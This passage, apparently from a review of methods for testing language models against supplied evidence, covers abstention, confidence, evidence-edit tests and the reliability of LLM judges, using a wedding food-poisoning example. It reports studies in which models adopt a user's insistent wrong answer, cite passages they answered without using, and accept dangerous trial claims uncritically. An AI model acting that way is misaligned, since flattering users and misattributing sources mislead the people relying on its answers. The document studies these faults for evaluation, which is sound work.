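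The weather questions are the weakest part of the study. With the full display, models committed on 55.7% of them, compared with 34.7% for cryptocurrency and 36.8% for sport. But the weather display included a rain probability from a forecasting system, and such forecasts have some skill even ten days ahead. A model that reads "24%" and answers "about 24%" may be reporting the evidence correctly, and Aggarwal recorded no outcomes to check such answers against. Because the forecast is useful but inconclusive evidence, scoring every answer as a failure repeats the mistake in answer E.

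### Partial evidence and a suggested answer

Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, tested questions that had known answers but varied how much of the evidence a model received. Four freely available models answered 709 difficult questions in 26,665 test conditions. "Complete" evidence included a passage with the answer. "Partial" evidence came from relevant documents that lacked it, and "neutral" evidence came from other documents that were probably on the same topic. This table shows how often each model abstained:

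| Model | Neutral evidence | Partial evidence | Complete evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 57.8% | 42.6% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3.5 | 41.8% | 27.9% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss | 31.9% | 21.2% | 2.4% |
| Nemotron | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Three of the models abstained much more often when the answer was missing, but Nemotron almost never did. All four abstained less with partial evidence than with neutral evidence. That could be reasonable if the partial evidence narrowed the possible answers, but the scoring had no credit for narrowed answers. Responses that offered several candidates were counted as "no single answer", along with responses that had no answer line. That category contained only 256 responses, about 1% of the total.

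Many of the conversations also contained a wrong answer the same model had given earlier. When the evidence was neutral, stating this answer confidently ("The answer is ...") lowered Gemma's abstention rate by 31.9 points. Gemma had abstained on 383 questions without the suggestion. With it, Gemma still abstained on 190 of them and adopted the wrong answer on 160.

By contrast, when an insistent user claimed to be certain and asked for confirmation, abstention with neutral evidence rose by 41.3 points for gpt-oss and 21.1 points for Qwen3.5. Pagadala and colleagues note that a model may have been unable to confirm the claim, so the request for confirmation, rather than the pressure, may explain the rise.

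A wrong suggestion can also lower accuracy when the evidence is complete. Nemotron's accuracy was 73.2% with no suggestion, 57.2% with the confident suggestion and 40.3% with the insistent user, whose wrong answer it adopted in 49.1% of responses. The insistent user also lowered gpt-oss's accuracy, but it abstained more often (8.3%) than it adopted the wrong answer (4.7%). A tester who recorded only accuracy could not tell whether a model had abstained or adopted the wrong answer.

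A model can fail to answer without abstaining. In a separate experiment with a search tool, Nemotron received the decisive passage at the start of 51 attempts. In 19 of them, it kept searching until it reached the limit and returned no answer. A grader should record these attempts as failures to finish, because the model never said the evidence was insufficient.

### Returning the candidates that remain

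A model that can't choose one answer can return the set of answers still in contention. Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026), in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, offer a rule for when to do this. They train five variants of a model on versions of the same data, with different settings, and record the lowest and highest probability that any variant gives each candidate. "Credal" refers to a set of probability assignments that are all reasonable to hold. The model commits to a candidate only if

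its lowest probability > the highest probability of every other candidate

Otherwise, it returns every candidate whose highest probability is at least as large as every candidate's lowest probability. For free-text answers, the method first groups those with the same meaning.

The dispute between the inspector and the epidemiologist shows how this works. They agree on the documents but began with different views of the rice. Treating the two people as two variants gives:

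| Dish | Inspector | Epidemiologist | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken salad | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Rice | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Any other dish | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The chicken salad's lowest probability, 0.50, doesn't exceed the rice's highest, so the rule returns both dishes and excludes the other fourteen, which is the first half of answer B.

If both people started from the inspector's view, however, the chicken salad would have a probability of 0.75 and the rice 0.25, and the rule would commit to the chicken salad, which is answer A. The rule returns several candidates when the variants disagree, but not when they agree and another candidate is still fairly likely. Manchingal and colleagues also give a version with a penalty for errors, which commits only if the lowest probability is at least penalty ÷ (1 + penalty). Kalai and colleagues proposed the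 same threshold for their confidence targets. With a penalty of 9, the threshold is 0.9, so the model would abstain rather than commit to the chicken salad, but it wouldn't name the two dishes.

In tests on multiple-choice questions, models using the basic rule committed to an answer on 73% to 91% of questions and were right on 89% to 98% of those. On questions about a passage, they committed on 31% to 48% when given the right passage, but on only 4% to 8% when Manchingal and colleagues replaced it with a wrong one. The rule had this effect without a tuned confidence threshold.

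The five variants share most of their parameters, so they can all make the same mistake, and following the rule then means committing to a wrong answer. The tests covered only short answers. Deciding which responses mean the same thing would be much harder for an explanation like "poor attendance, made worse by untrained tutors".

### What stated confidence measures

Withholding answers with low stated confidence is simpler, but it works only if that confidence tracks correctness. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested this with eight models. Each model answered a question and rated its confidence without being told about a later step, in which it saw its answer again and chose whether to show it to a user or reply "I don't know".

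Kumaran measured how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, and how well it separated answers the model later kept from those it withheld, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Stated confidence scored between 0.51 and 0.77 for correctness, and on average 0.16 higher for whether the model kept its answer. The probability a model assigned to its answer while producing it, which a developer can sometimes read directly, showed no such gap.

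The gap alone doesn't prove much, because if a model withholds every answer below a certain confidence, its confidence will predict that decision better than it predicts correctness, even if the confidence is an honest but noisy estimate of correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that the answer's probability could account for, in the four models that don't write out their reasoning. The remainder had a median score of 0.64 for predicting the later decision, but only 0.49 for predicting correctness. This suggests that stated confidence reflects more than an estimate of correctness.

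Evidence from inside one model, Gemma 4, fits that reading. A simple program read the model's internal activity from just after Gemma 4 answered, before it was asked whether to keep the answer. The program predicted whether the model would keep the answer with a score of 0.94, and whether the answer was correct with a score of 0.66.

Stated confidence still separated right from wrong answers better than chance, and models withheld wrong answers more often than right ones in every main test. For models that reason at length, stated confidence predicted correctness better than the answer's probability did in four of seven comparisons, so developers can't simply replace one with the other.

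Aggarwal's results aren't directly comparable with Kumaran's, though they seem to conflict. Commitment rose by nearly 48 points in Aggarwal's results, while the average stated probability moved only from 4.7 to 7.7 points away from 50%. But those models gave a probability only when they committed, and it was the probability of a price rise, not of their own answer being correct. Kumaran's questions had known answers and came without documents, so the experiments don't show how confidence relates to supplied evidence. If a model gave answer A and said it was 90% confident, the inspector could expect it to keep chicken salad as its answer, but she would still have to read the laboratory report to find out that nobody had ruled out the rice.

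## Whether the answer changes when the evidence changes

An inspector who reads the three wedding documents can confirm that they support answer B, but not that the model used them. A model might name the chicken salad and the rice because people blame those dishes in many of its training texts. It would then give the same answer even if the survey results had been evidence against them.

Evidence dependence means that a response changes when the relevant evidence changes. A tester can check whether an answer is supported using one set of documents, but to measure dependence, the tester also has to see how the model answers when given different documents.

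### Citations added after the answer

A model can write an answer from memory and then cite a passage that happens to agree with it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) calls this post-rationalisation and tests for it by copying words from a model's answer into an unrelated document. If the model then cites that document, the citation is poor evidence of where the answer came from.

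In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test on a small model. The model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and had cited an article about him. When they added four words from its answer to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited that summary instead. It switched its citation for 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 3% on a set based on other web pages. Three versions of the model trained further with rewards for correct answers did no better. The test shows that matching words can lead a model to cite a text, but it doesn't prove that the answer came from memory.

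Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested the source of the answer more directly. They took a fact that appeared in both the answer and the passages, such as a date, replaced it with a false one throughout the passages, and asked the question again. A model that gave the false date had used the passages, while one that repeated the original date had used its memory. Six small models answered from memory for 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims that gave a clear result. In the four larger ones, 89% to 100% of these answers still included a citation.

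Programs that check whether a passage supports a claim did no better than chance at telling whether an answer came from the passage or from memory. This was partly the programs' fault, because the edited passages contradicted the answers from memory and a better checker would have detected that. But the original passages agreed with the answers from memory, so even a perfect checker would have marked those answers as supported.

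Answering from memory is a fault when the instructions limit the model to the retrieved documents, or when a citation misleads the reader about where the answer came from. In other cases it may be acceptable. *A Tale of Trust and Accuracy* (2024) points out that a user may want a model to combine what it learned in training with the documents it retrieves.

### Changing one piece of evidence

A basic test of evidence dependence has five steps.

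1. Ask the question with the original documents and record the answer.
2. Remove, reverse or replace one piece of evidence, leaving the question and everything else the same.
3. Work out which answer the edited documents warrant, before seeing the new response.
4. Ask the question again in a fresh conversation.
5. Compare the change in the answer with the change that the edit warranted.

Here are some possible edits to the wedding documents:

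| Edit | Warranted answer |
|---|---|
| None | The chicken salad or the rice, and the chicken salad is likelier |
| Reverse the survey so that it favours the rice three to one | The same two dishes, and the rice is likelier |
| Remove the survey | The same two dishes, with neither ahead |
| Remove the laboratory report | Any of the four buffet dishes, with the chicken salad still ahead of the rice |
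| Have the laboratory clear the rice instead of the potato salad | The chicken salad or the potato salad |
| Change the caterer's name | No change from the original |

Changing the caterer's name is a useful control, because a model that changes its answer after every edit isn't following the evidence either. In Aggarwal's experiment, invented market figures raised commitment about as much as real ones, so a tester also needs to check that a model responds to a document's contents and not just to its presence.

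If the survey results were reversed, answer B should reverse its ordering and keep both dishes. Answers C and E would stay the same, so they fail to reflect the survey. Answer A might change from the chicken salad to the rice, which would show that the model had used the survey, but both versions of A claim too much.

If a model states probabilities, the tester can also check how much they change. Reversing the survey should change the inspector's odds on the chicken salad from 3:1 to 1:3. The epidemiologist, who initially thought the rice was three times as likely, should go from 1:1 to 1:9. Both sets of odds change by a factor of nine, so the tester doesn't have to decide whose starting point was right. A model that moved from 75% to 60% would have changed its odds by only a factor of two.

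### Making an edit that works

An edit to the evidence can easily leave the warranted answer unchanged, because another passage may repeat or imply the original fact. *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* (Chu, Damm and colleagues, 2026) edits evidence for questions that require facts from several passages. In one example, the answer is the country where a work's author was born, so changing the birthplace from Paris to Berlin should change the answer from France to Germany.

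For each question, a language model changed one claim in one passage. The edited passages had to support exactly one new answer and no longer support the old one, and the original passages could not already support the new one. Of 7,276 questions, 5,169 (71.0%) had an edit that passed every check. The same model made and checked the edits, but people later reviewed a sample from the final collection and approved about 97% of it.

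About 88% of questions from one source remained, but only 60% from MuSiQue, the source on which models were least accurate. A test built this way may therefore end up with easier questions than it started with. Every question also had a single right answer, whereas an edit to the wedding documents can change the ranking, the set of dishes or both.

Chu and colleagues made these edits to train models to avoid what they call the local-global gap, where the evidence supports every step of the reasoning, but the reasoning addresses a different question or doesn't establish the stated answer. For example, one model was asked which film's director was born first. It correctly worked out that the director of *Moonstruck* was born before the director of *Please Give*, but then answered *Please Give*.

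People found this gap in 145 of 2,598 responses. Support checkers caught at most 11.0% of the cases when set to flag no more than 5% of reliable responses. A judge that compared the reasoning with the question caught 42.1%, and a program that compared the answer with the reasoning caught 42.8%. A tester should therefore check whether both the reasoning and the answer change. For example, after the survey is reversed, a model might write that the survey now points to the rice but still conclude that the chicken salad was to blame.

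Training on the edited examples raised average accuracy to 92.8%, but the share of responses with the gap also rose, from 5.4% to 6.2%. A model that uses individual facts better may still give a final answer that doesn't follow from them.

### Familiar facts and invented ones

A tester can also replace nearly all the facts in a text that the model might remember. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026), in *MemoReason*, took 100 Wikipedia introductions on famous subjects, such as the Apollo programme, and wrote 12 questions about each. They then made ten versions of each text with invented names, numbers and dates. Rules kept the new texts coherent. For example, the injured and dead still had to add up to the total casualties, and events had to stay in order.

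Every version required the same reasoning, so a model that relied only on the text should have done equally well on all of them. On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the facts, all nine models scored 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points lower on the invented versions. The largest drop for a single type of question was 15.7 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest overall accuracy, but its error rate rose from 4.3% to 7.7%.

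The models' advantage on familiar material doesn't seem to come from recalling the real answers. If it did, many of their mistakes on the invented texts should have matched those answers, but only 1.0% to 3.2% of the mistakes on reasoning questions did. Familiar material seems to help models reason in some other way, which the experiment doesn't identify. Neither using a model that writes out its reasoning step by step nor giving a model more reasoning effort removed the difference.

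Tighidet and colleagues also tried replacing only some of the facts. Accuracy fell as the share of invented facts rose towards half, then partly recovered as the text became wholly invented. Mixed texts may be harder because they contradict what a model has learned about names it still recognises. This could help explain why Abbas and colleagues, who changed one fact in otherwise familiar passages, found that models answered from memory more often. A tester who wants to know how a model handles a private inquiry, such as the one about the wedding, would do better to use wholly invented documents.

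### Supporting, misleading and irrelevant documents

Removing a document can help one model and harm another. Zhou (2026), in *Preference Is Not Intervention*, gave nine models 100 questions with eight documents each, then removed the documents one at a time. The effect of a document was:

effect = score with all the documents − score without that document

A positive effect means that the document helped the model match the answer key. Removing a document changed the score in 13% to 37% of cases, depending on the model. When a document affected both models in a pair, it helped one and harmed the other in 33.3% of cases.

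A document can have a harmful effect even when a model uses it correctly. If the rice really made the guests ill, correctly following the survey would lower the model's score.

In a second experiment, Zhou gave 13 models either no document or one that was supporting, misleading or irrelevant. For each pair of models, Zhou measured how often the direction of a document's effect differed between them, then tested whether the pattern of differences on half the questions reappeared on the other half. The table gives the correlation between the two halves.

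| Document | Open-ended questions | Same questions with two options | True-or-false fact-checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.66 |
| Misleading | 0.10 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Irrelevant | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.38 |

In the two-option version, where models had to choose between the right answer and the one the misleading document supported, the pattern for misleading documents became much more stable. But the change across all documents, from 0.345 to 0.479, had a margin of error that included zero, and the figure for misleading documents could be measured only when the right answer was option A. Zhou therefore treats the effect of limiting the options as suggestive.

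Because the figures for open-ended questions are low, a short test is a poor basis for labelling one model as more easily misled than another. The low figures are also a reason not to replace the inspector's question with a choice between two dishes, since the models may respond differently to misleading evidence when given a choice.

### A test without an answer key

The martingale test, which needs no answer key or edited documents, uses a rule of probability. Before seeing new evidence, a rational person's expected future belief equals her present belief. If she expects reading a survey to make her more confident, she should already be more confident.

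Suppose that the survey could have favoured either dish by three to one. The epidemiologist begins with a probability of 0.25 for the chicken salad. By her own reckoning, the survey has a 0.375 chance of favouring the chicken salad, which would raise her probability to 0.5. It has a 0.625 chance of favouring the rice, which would lower it to 0.1. Her expected belief is:

(0.375 × 0.5) + (0.625 × 0.1) = 0.25

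She will change her mind whatever the survey shows, but she can't predict the average direction in advance.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, applied this rule to models by recording their beliefs as they reasoned about many questions. They then fitted a line to the results:

change in belief = M × earlier belief + constant

M, the slope relating changes in the model's probabilities to its earlier probabilities, should be zero. If the earlier probabilities predict the changes, something besides the evidence is affecting them. When M is positive, high probabilities tend to rise and low ones to fall, so the model's reasoning is making it more confident in its original view.

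When models reasoned step by step, M was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, instructions and subject. It averaged 0.037 per step on forecasting questions and 0.103 on contested opinions from an online forum. On forecasting questions, predictions tended to be less accurate when M was further from zero. The study tested only models that are now old.

The results cover changes during reasoning; He and colleagues leave changes after reading new documents for future work. They also relied on a language model to estimate beliefs from the text, and its estimates agreed fairly well with those of two people (correlations of 0.72 and 0.88). But a response that opens cautiously and ends with a firm verdict could still look like a growing belief.

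A model whose answer never changes would get a perfect score of zero. *Martingale Posterior Predictive Coherence* (2026), a mathematical paper, describes the martingale condition as necessary for coherent beliefs and treats whether it is sufficient as a separate question. A tester should therefore also make an edit that ought to change the answer, such as reversing the survey's findings, and check whether the answer changes.

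The test can also raise a false alarm if a model's first estimates are too cautious. Suppose that claims the model rates at 75% are true 90% of the time, and claims it rates at 25% are true 10% of the time. If accurate documents then settle every question, the model's probabilities rise by 0.15 on average in the first group and fall by 0.15 in the second. M would be 0.6, although the documents caused every change. A tester who knows the answers to some of the questions can check the first estimates against them.

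A good score also gives little information about other habits of reasoning. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* compares this test with measures of faults such as inconsistency and repeating common wisdom, and reports very limited transfer between them.

### When the evidence is false

The main objection to rewarding models for changing their answers when the evidence changes is that the evidence may be false. A model that follows a forged laboratory report will clear the wrong dish, yet it would get full marks on a test of whether its answer depends on the evidence.

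In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) tested extreme cases in medicine. They began with 203 questions about treatments, each with the clinical trials needed to answer it. They then created 809 altered questions by replacing the treatment in both the question and the trial reports with a made-up word, a different medical treatment, an everyday object such as a bowling ball, or a toxic substance such as mustard gas.

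When the real treatments in the trial results were replaced, nine models still mostly drew the conclusion that the results implied. Even when the models were told to be sceptical, each one's average rate of "uncertain" answers was less than 13 percentage points higher for the replacements than for the real treatments. When the replacements were toxic substances, as many as 80% of responses showed no sign in their reasoning that anything was wrong. Adding another model's warnings about the evidence increased uncertainty only slightly in two small models.

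One position is that the models did what the user asked. The questions began with "Given these studies", and someone who asks what a set of trials found may not want the model's opinion of the treatment. A model that rejects every surprising document would also be useless for reporting a surprising discovery.

The other position is that a model should question a report that mustard gas improved patients' health, as a doctor would. Readers may act on a confident medical answer without examining the trials. Mo and colleagues accept that models should generally follow the documents, and they don't propose a rule for every case. But they argue that current models put too much weight on faithfulness and too little on safety.

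A response can largely meet both demands by separating what the documents report from whether the reader should believe them. It could state that the trials report a benefit, then warn that the treatment is poisonous and that the reports need checking. Similarly, in 25.7% of its records, Qwen2.5-14B, the largest model that Abbas and colleagues tested, gave the altered fact, stated the one it had learned and objected to the source. The scoring program discarded these responses because they contained both values, but a good test should give them credit.

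An objection also needs grounds. If the reversed survey listed more guests than the guest list did, the documents would justify doubting the survey. If the only reason for doubt was that chicken often causes food poisoning, the answer should state that reason and still report that the survey points to the rice. The inspector can then decide how much weight to give the general pattern.

### Practical limits

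An edit that looks unnatural may measure a model's suspicion instead of its use of evidence. Abbas and colleagues changed dates by different amounts and recorded how often two models answered from memory:

| Change to the date | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

The rate depends heavily on the edit, so a tester should report the edit along with the rate. Even small editing mistakes can change the rate. An earlier version of the experiment left the original facts in the passages' titles, which roughly doubled the measured rates.

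*COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) requires a valid edit to change the meaning and not just the wording, keep the same type of fact and form of sentence, and remain grammatical and plausible. People can check these conditions, but some bad edits will probably remain. In an audit of 100 edited pieces of evidence for *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (2026), reviewers found 92% plausible and free of signs of editing. Only 88% matched the intended verdict, so about one edit in eight would have given the grader the wrong expected answer.

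Answers can also change when nobody has edited anything. Zhou accidentally ran one model twice on the same questions, with settings meant to make its output repeatable. Of the 122 document effects that appeared in at least one run, about 12% did not keep the same direction, mostly because an effect appeared in one run and not in the other. A tester therefore needs to repeat the unedited question and subtract the ordinary variation:

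effect of the edit = share of answers that change after it − share that change without it

Khan and Bhuyan show that a test without such a comparison can mislead. In one version of their experiment, they altered passages that the model already cited elsewhere in its answer, so the citation rate without the alteration was 100%. With the alteration, models cited the passage in 79% to 90% of cases, which looks alarming only if the first rate is left out.

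Open answers are harder to compare because a model can express the same conclusion in many ways. COVERAGE-TRACE avoids comparing two answers by keeping one text fixed and measuring how much the probability a model assigns to it falls when the source changes. It is meant to detect facts missing from summaries, but a tester could adapt it to the wedding example. Reversing the survey should lower the probability of "the chicken salad is likelier" but barely change that of "the chicken salad or the rice". The method requires access to a model's probabilities, which developers don't always provide.

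*Would this change your answer?* (2026) instead turns a behaviour into a yes-or-no question, measures how often the answer is yes, and sets a threshold of 30 percentage points for a change. For the wedding, the question could be whether a response ranks the chicken salad above the rice. If 18 of 20 responses did so with the original survey and 3 of 20 with the reversed one, the rate would fall from 90% to 15%. A second question, whether the response keeps both dishes, should get about the same answers with either survey. A language model can classify the responses, though it may favour its own knowledge over the edited documents. It will also miss any change that the tester didn't think to ask about.

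## How reliable the graders are

Every measure described so far, including the comparison of a model's answers before and after an edit, depends on a grader reading the answers correctly. A score is valid if it reflects the property the tester wants to measure. It is reliable if another run or another grader would produce the same score.

A judge that always gives answer A, "the chicken salad", full marks is perfectly reliable, but its scores are not a valid measure of whether an answer is warranted. If a judge gives answer B full marks on Monday and half marks on Tuesday, it is unreliable, and at least one of those scores must be wrong.

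### What the judge receives

A judge can't compare an answer with documents it doesn't have. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives an example from RAGTruth, the collection of annotated responses. A user asked the average cost of adding a second floor to a house, and the system replied that the passages it had retrieved didn't allow an answer. One of the passages gave a price range per square foot, so the reply had the same fault as answer E. A judge that received only the reply found nothing wrong with it in three separate runs. When the judge also received the passages, it flagged the reply because of the price range.

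Kumar and colleagues measured the effect by giving three judges 1,100 claims that people had labelled, with and without the source document. They scored the judges by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of faulty claims a judge flags and the share of sound claims it passes, so guessing scores 0.5. The best judge without the document scored 0.587, while the worst judge with it scored 0.775. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, so supplying the document improved accuracy far more than paying for a better judge.

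A source document helps only if it is the right one for the question. In another test, a judge made 12.4 false complaints per error-free answer with no source, 7.5 with the correct source, and 20.9 with a source from a different question.

A judge can find nearly as many errors with a short extract as with the whole source. When it received only the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the text, the judge found 90.8% of the errors, compared with 92.7% when it received the full text. An extract would be risky for the inspector's question, because the sentences closest to "It was the chicken salad" could easily all be about the chicken salad. The extract would then omit the fact that the laboratory hadn't cleared the rice.

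Feedback from a poorly informed judge can also make a model's revised answers worse than the originals. Kumar and colleagues tested this with instructions that included constraints on length, format and keywords, and used a program to count how many the answers met. The share of constraints met fell from 84% to 70% after feedback from a judge that had seen the answers but not the instructions. Simply telling the model to revise raised the share to 87%.

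The share still fell by 8 percentage points when the judge saw the user's request without the constraints, a less extreme condition than hiding the whole task. Similarly, a judge that hasn't seen the wedding documents might advise a model to make answer B more decisive, and the model would then replace a warranted answer with one that claims too much.

Kumar and colleagues based their predictions on a theory of control systems and set a pass mark for each one before running the experiments. Of the 81 predictions they tested, 50 got the direction of the effect right, but only 32 met their pass marks. This makes the measured effects a better guide to designing a grader than the theory. Many were measured with a single judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, so testers should measure them again with the judge they plan to use.

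### Reference answers that mislead the judge

Giving a judge a reference answer can undo much of the benefit of giving it the source. Kumar and colleagues had a judge look for errors in summaries of news articles and measured its precision, the share of reported errors that were real. Precision was 0.544 without the article and 0.739 with it. When the judge also received a correct summary written by a person, precision fell to 0.579, which erased 82% of the gain from the article.

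This is probably because an article has many acceptable summaries. A sentence can be true to the article but missing from the reference summary, and a judge that relies on the reference will flag it as unsupported. The judge flagged 31% of the correct sentences when given only the article, and 70% when also given the reference summary.

On questions with a single correct answer, the graders' balanced accuracy was 0.645 with neither a source nor a reference answer, 0.852 with only the source, and 0.919 with only the reference answer. Part of the reference answer's advantage is automatic, because a correct answer to such a question repeats it.

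The inspector's question is more like the summaries. If answer B were the reference, a judge might mark down a response that reached the same conclusion and also suggested testing the leftover rice. Simpler kinds of grading have the same problem when their reference lists are incomplete, but here the judge makes the mistake even though it has the documents.

A judge can also ignore a reference that conflicts with what it learned in training. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced the reference answers to factual questions with wrong ones. Thirteen judges then graded two responses to each question. They should have accepted the response that matched the new reference and rejected the one that matched the original. The table shows how often four of them did this on SciQ, a set of science questions, when the new reference was a random answer of the same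 type.

| Judge | Accuracy with the original reference | Accuracy with the swapped reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen-3-30B with step-by-step reasoning | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

A judge that rejected every response would score 50%. Lee and colleagues report that accuracy fell most on responses that matched the swapped reference. This drop almost disappeared when the new reference agreed with the answer the judge would have given. This suggests that the judges could do the task but relied more on their own knowledge than on the reference.

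Lee and colleagues' results support the claim that larger models were not consistently better than smaller ones in the same family. They don't support the paper's broader conclusion that the fault persists in more capable models and is a fundamental limitation. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 percentage points in each of its eight tests, and step-by-step reasoning removed most of the drop for Qwen-3-30B. The random swaps were also extreme, since the new answer to a question about a goalkeeper could be someone who had never played football. Testers should still check for the fault, but GPT-5's scores are good evidence that a judge can largely avoid it.

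A judge can rely too heavily on a reference, as one did with the news articles, or ignore it, as others did with the science questions. This may be because the articles described particular events, which the judge's training probably didn't cover in much detail, whereas the science questions had well-known answers. A model's training wouldn't reveal which dish was contaminated at the wedding, but it would often include the fact that chicken and rice can both cause food poisoning.

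Other helpful-looking material can mislead even recent judges. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) asked judges to spot answers that cited an internet standard after a newer one had replaced it. The judges had the titles, dates and abstracts of both standards. In some tests they also had a line from a register of replacements, but for 24 of the faulty answers the register omitted the replacement and listed the old standard as still in force.

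| Judge | Errors caught from the texts alone | Errors caught with the incomplete register |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 of 24 | 1 of 24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

Rewording the line as "no replacement recorded", which was true, did not help. When Shah and colleagues labelled the line as an unverified note or warned that the register was incomplete, three of the judges caught most of what the line had made them miss, but they also raised false alarms again. Similarly, a judge given a summary table with the entry "Rice: no contamination recorded" might treat the rice as cleared, even if the full laboratory report showed that nobody had tested it.

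### Whether judges penalise hedging

Some LLM judges give lower marks to an answer just because it sounds unsure. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tests this with *EMBER*, a benchmark that adds phrases such as "I'm not sure" to answers without changing whether they are correct. On correct answers written by GPT-4, the small model Llama-3-8B agreed with the human verdict 95.0% of the time without a hedge, but only 47.8% with one. For the larger Llama-3-70B, agreement fell only from 94.8% to 91.8%. Human judges were not biased against the hedges.

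*I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) later found a similar bias when models assessed confident and hedged job interview answers with the same technical content. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model credited only 2 of 11 hedged interviews with at least basic competence. The sample is small, and neither study included the judges that testers use in late 2026, so the current size of the bias is unknown.

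A judge that checks a fact against a reference should ignore an added "I'm not sure". For the inspector's question, the judge has to take hedges into account because it is checking whether an answer is warranted, and B is better than A only while the evidence hasn't ruled out the rice. A tester can find out whether the judge does this by having it grade A and B twice, once with the original documents and once with a laboratory report that also rules out the rice.

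| Laboratory report | Answer that should score higher | Choice of a judge that always prefers certainty | Choice of a judge that always prefers hedging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | B | A | B |
| Also clears the rice | A | A | B |

A judge passes both tests only if its preference changes with the report. Some bias may come from the tester's instructions, such as HeurekaBench's rule against hedged findings.

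### Leniency and harshness

Kumar and colleagues found that withholding the reference mostly made the judge reject correct answers, rather than pass plausible wrong ones as it did with the reply about the house extension. On single-answer questions, a judge with neither the source nor the reference flagged 54% of the correct answers as wrong, compared with 4.4% when it had the reference. Its balanced accuracy implies that it caught about 83% of the wrong answers without help and 88% with the reference.

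These judges were told to look for errors, which may have encouraged them to find some. A judge asked for an overall mark out of ten could behave differently, so harshness and leniency need to be measured separately for each task.

A judge with a checklist can be lenient. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) wrote short answers to science questions, each with a list of ten points it might contain. Zhu often replaced an omitted point with a sentence on the same sub-topic. Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected only 0.1% of the points that were present but accepted 10.4% of those that were absent. Because nearly all its mistakes raised the score, it gave each answer almost half a point too much on average.

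In the inspector's case, the sentence "The buffet also included rice" could cause this mistake. It mentions the rice but not the possibility that the rice made anybody ill, so it shouldn't earn the point for keeping the rice as a candidate. A few badly worded points may cause much of the leniency. In Zhu's test, five of 130 checklist points accounted for 25 of the judge's 85 errors, so a tester who looked at errors point by point would know which ones to rewrite.

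### Repeat runs and other graders

The simplest way to check reliability is to grade the same responses again. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared ordinary LLM judges with decision models, which give a probability for each permitted verdict and write no explanation. In a small check, two runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna gave the same verdict on 71 of 82 criteria. The Decider, a decision model from Perplexity, repeated all its verdicts when run again a few minutes later.

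The Decider's verdicts could still be wrong. In its main configuration, they matched the human labels 41.1% to 80.3% of the time across nine sets of responses, most of which were rated on scales with several levels. Repeating the test doesn't reveal a mistake that recurs on every run.

Human labels vary too, even when experts provide them. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn et al., 2026), three qualified examiners graded 15 essay answers from a mock Thai bar exam. One essay received 1, 7 and 8 points out of 10. It reached the right conclusion but failed to cite the section of the law that decided the case. The official rules give 0 or 1 for a right conclusion with unusable reasoning and 7 or 8 for one with good reasoning, but they don't cover this omission.

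Graders could disagree about Answer B in the same way. It reaches the warranted conclusion without citing any of the three documents, so a strict grader might call it unsupported and a generous one might give it full marks. The rubric should specify whether an answer must cite its evidence, or the score will depend on who grades it.

Law examiners often give the same answer very different marks. *GPBAM* (Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of German law cases, cites work in which many markers graded the same answers. On a scale from 0 to 18, the lowest and highest marks for an answer were 6.47 points apart on average. Two markers chosen at random would usually differ by less, but when a benchmark relies on one expert, readers can't tell how much a score depends on that expert.

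### Agreement beyond chance

Two graders will sometimes agree by luck, especially when they give most responses the same verdict. Suppose that two graders decide whether each of 100 responses to the inspector is warranted:

| | Second grader accepts | Second grader rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First grader accepts | 82 | 8 | 90 |
| First grader rejects | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

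They agree on 84 responses, which looks good. But if each had accepted 90 responses at random, they would have agreed on 82 of them on average, because (0.9 × 0.9) + (0.1 × 0.1) = 0.82. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the graders have filled:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

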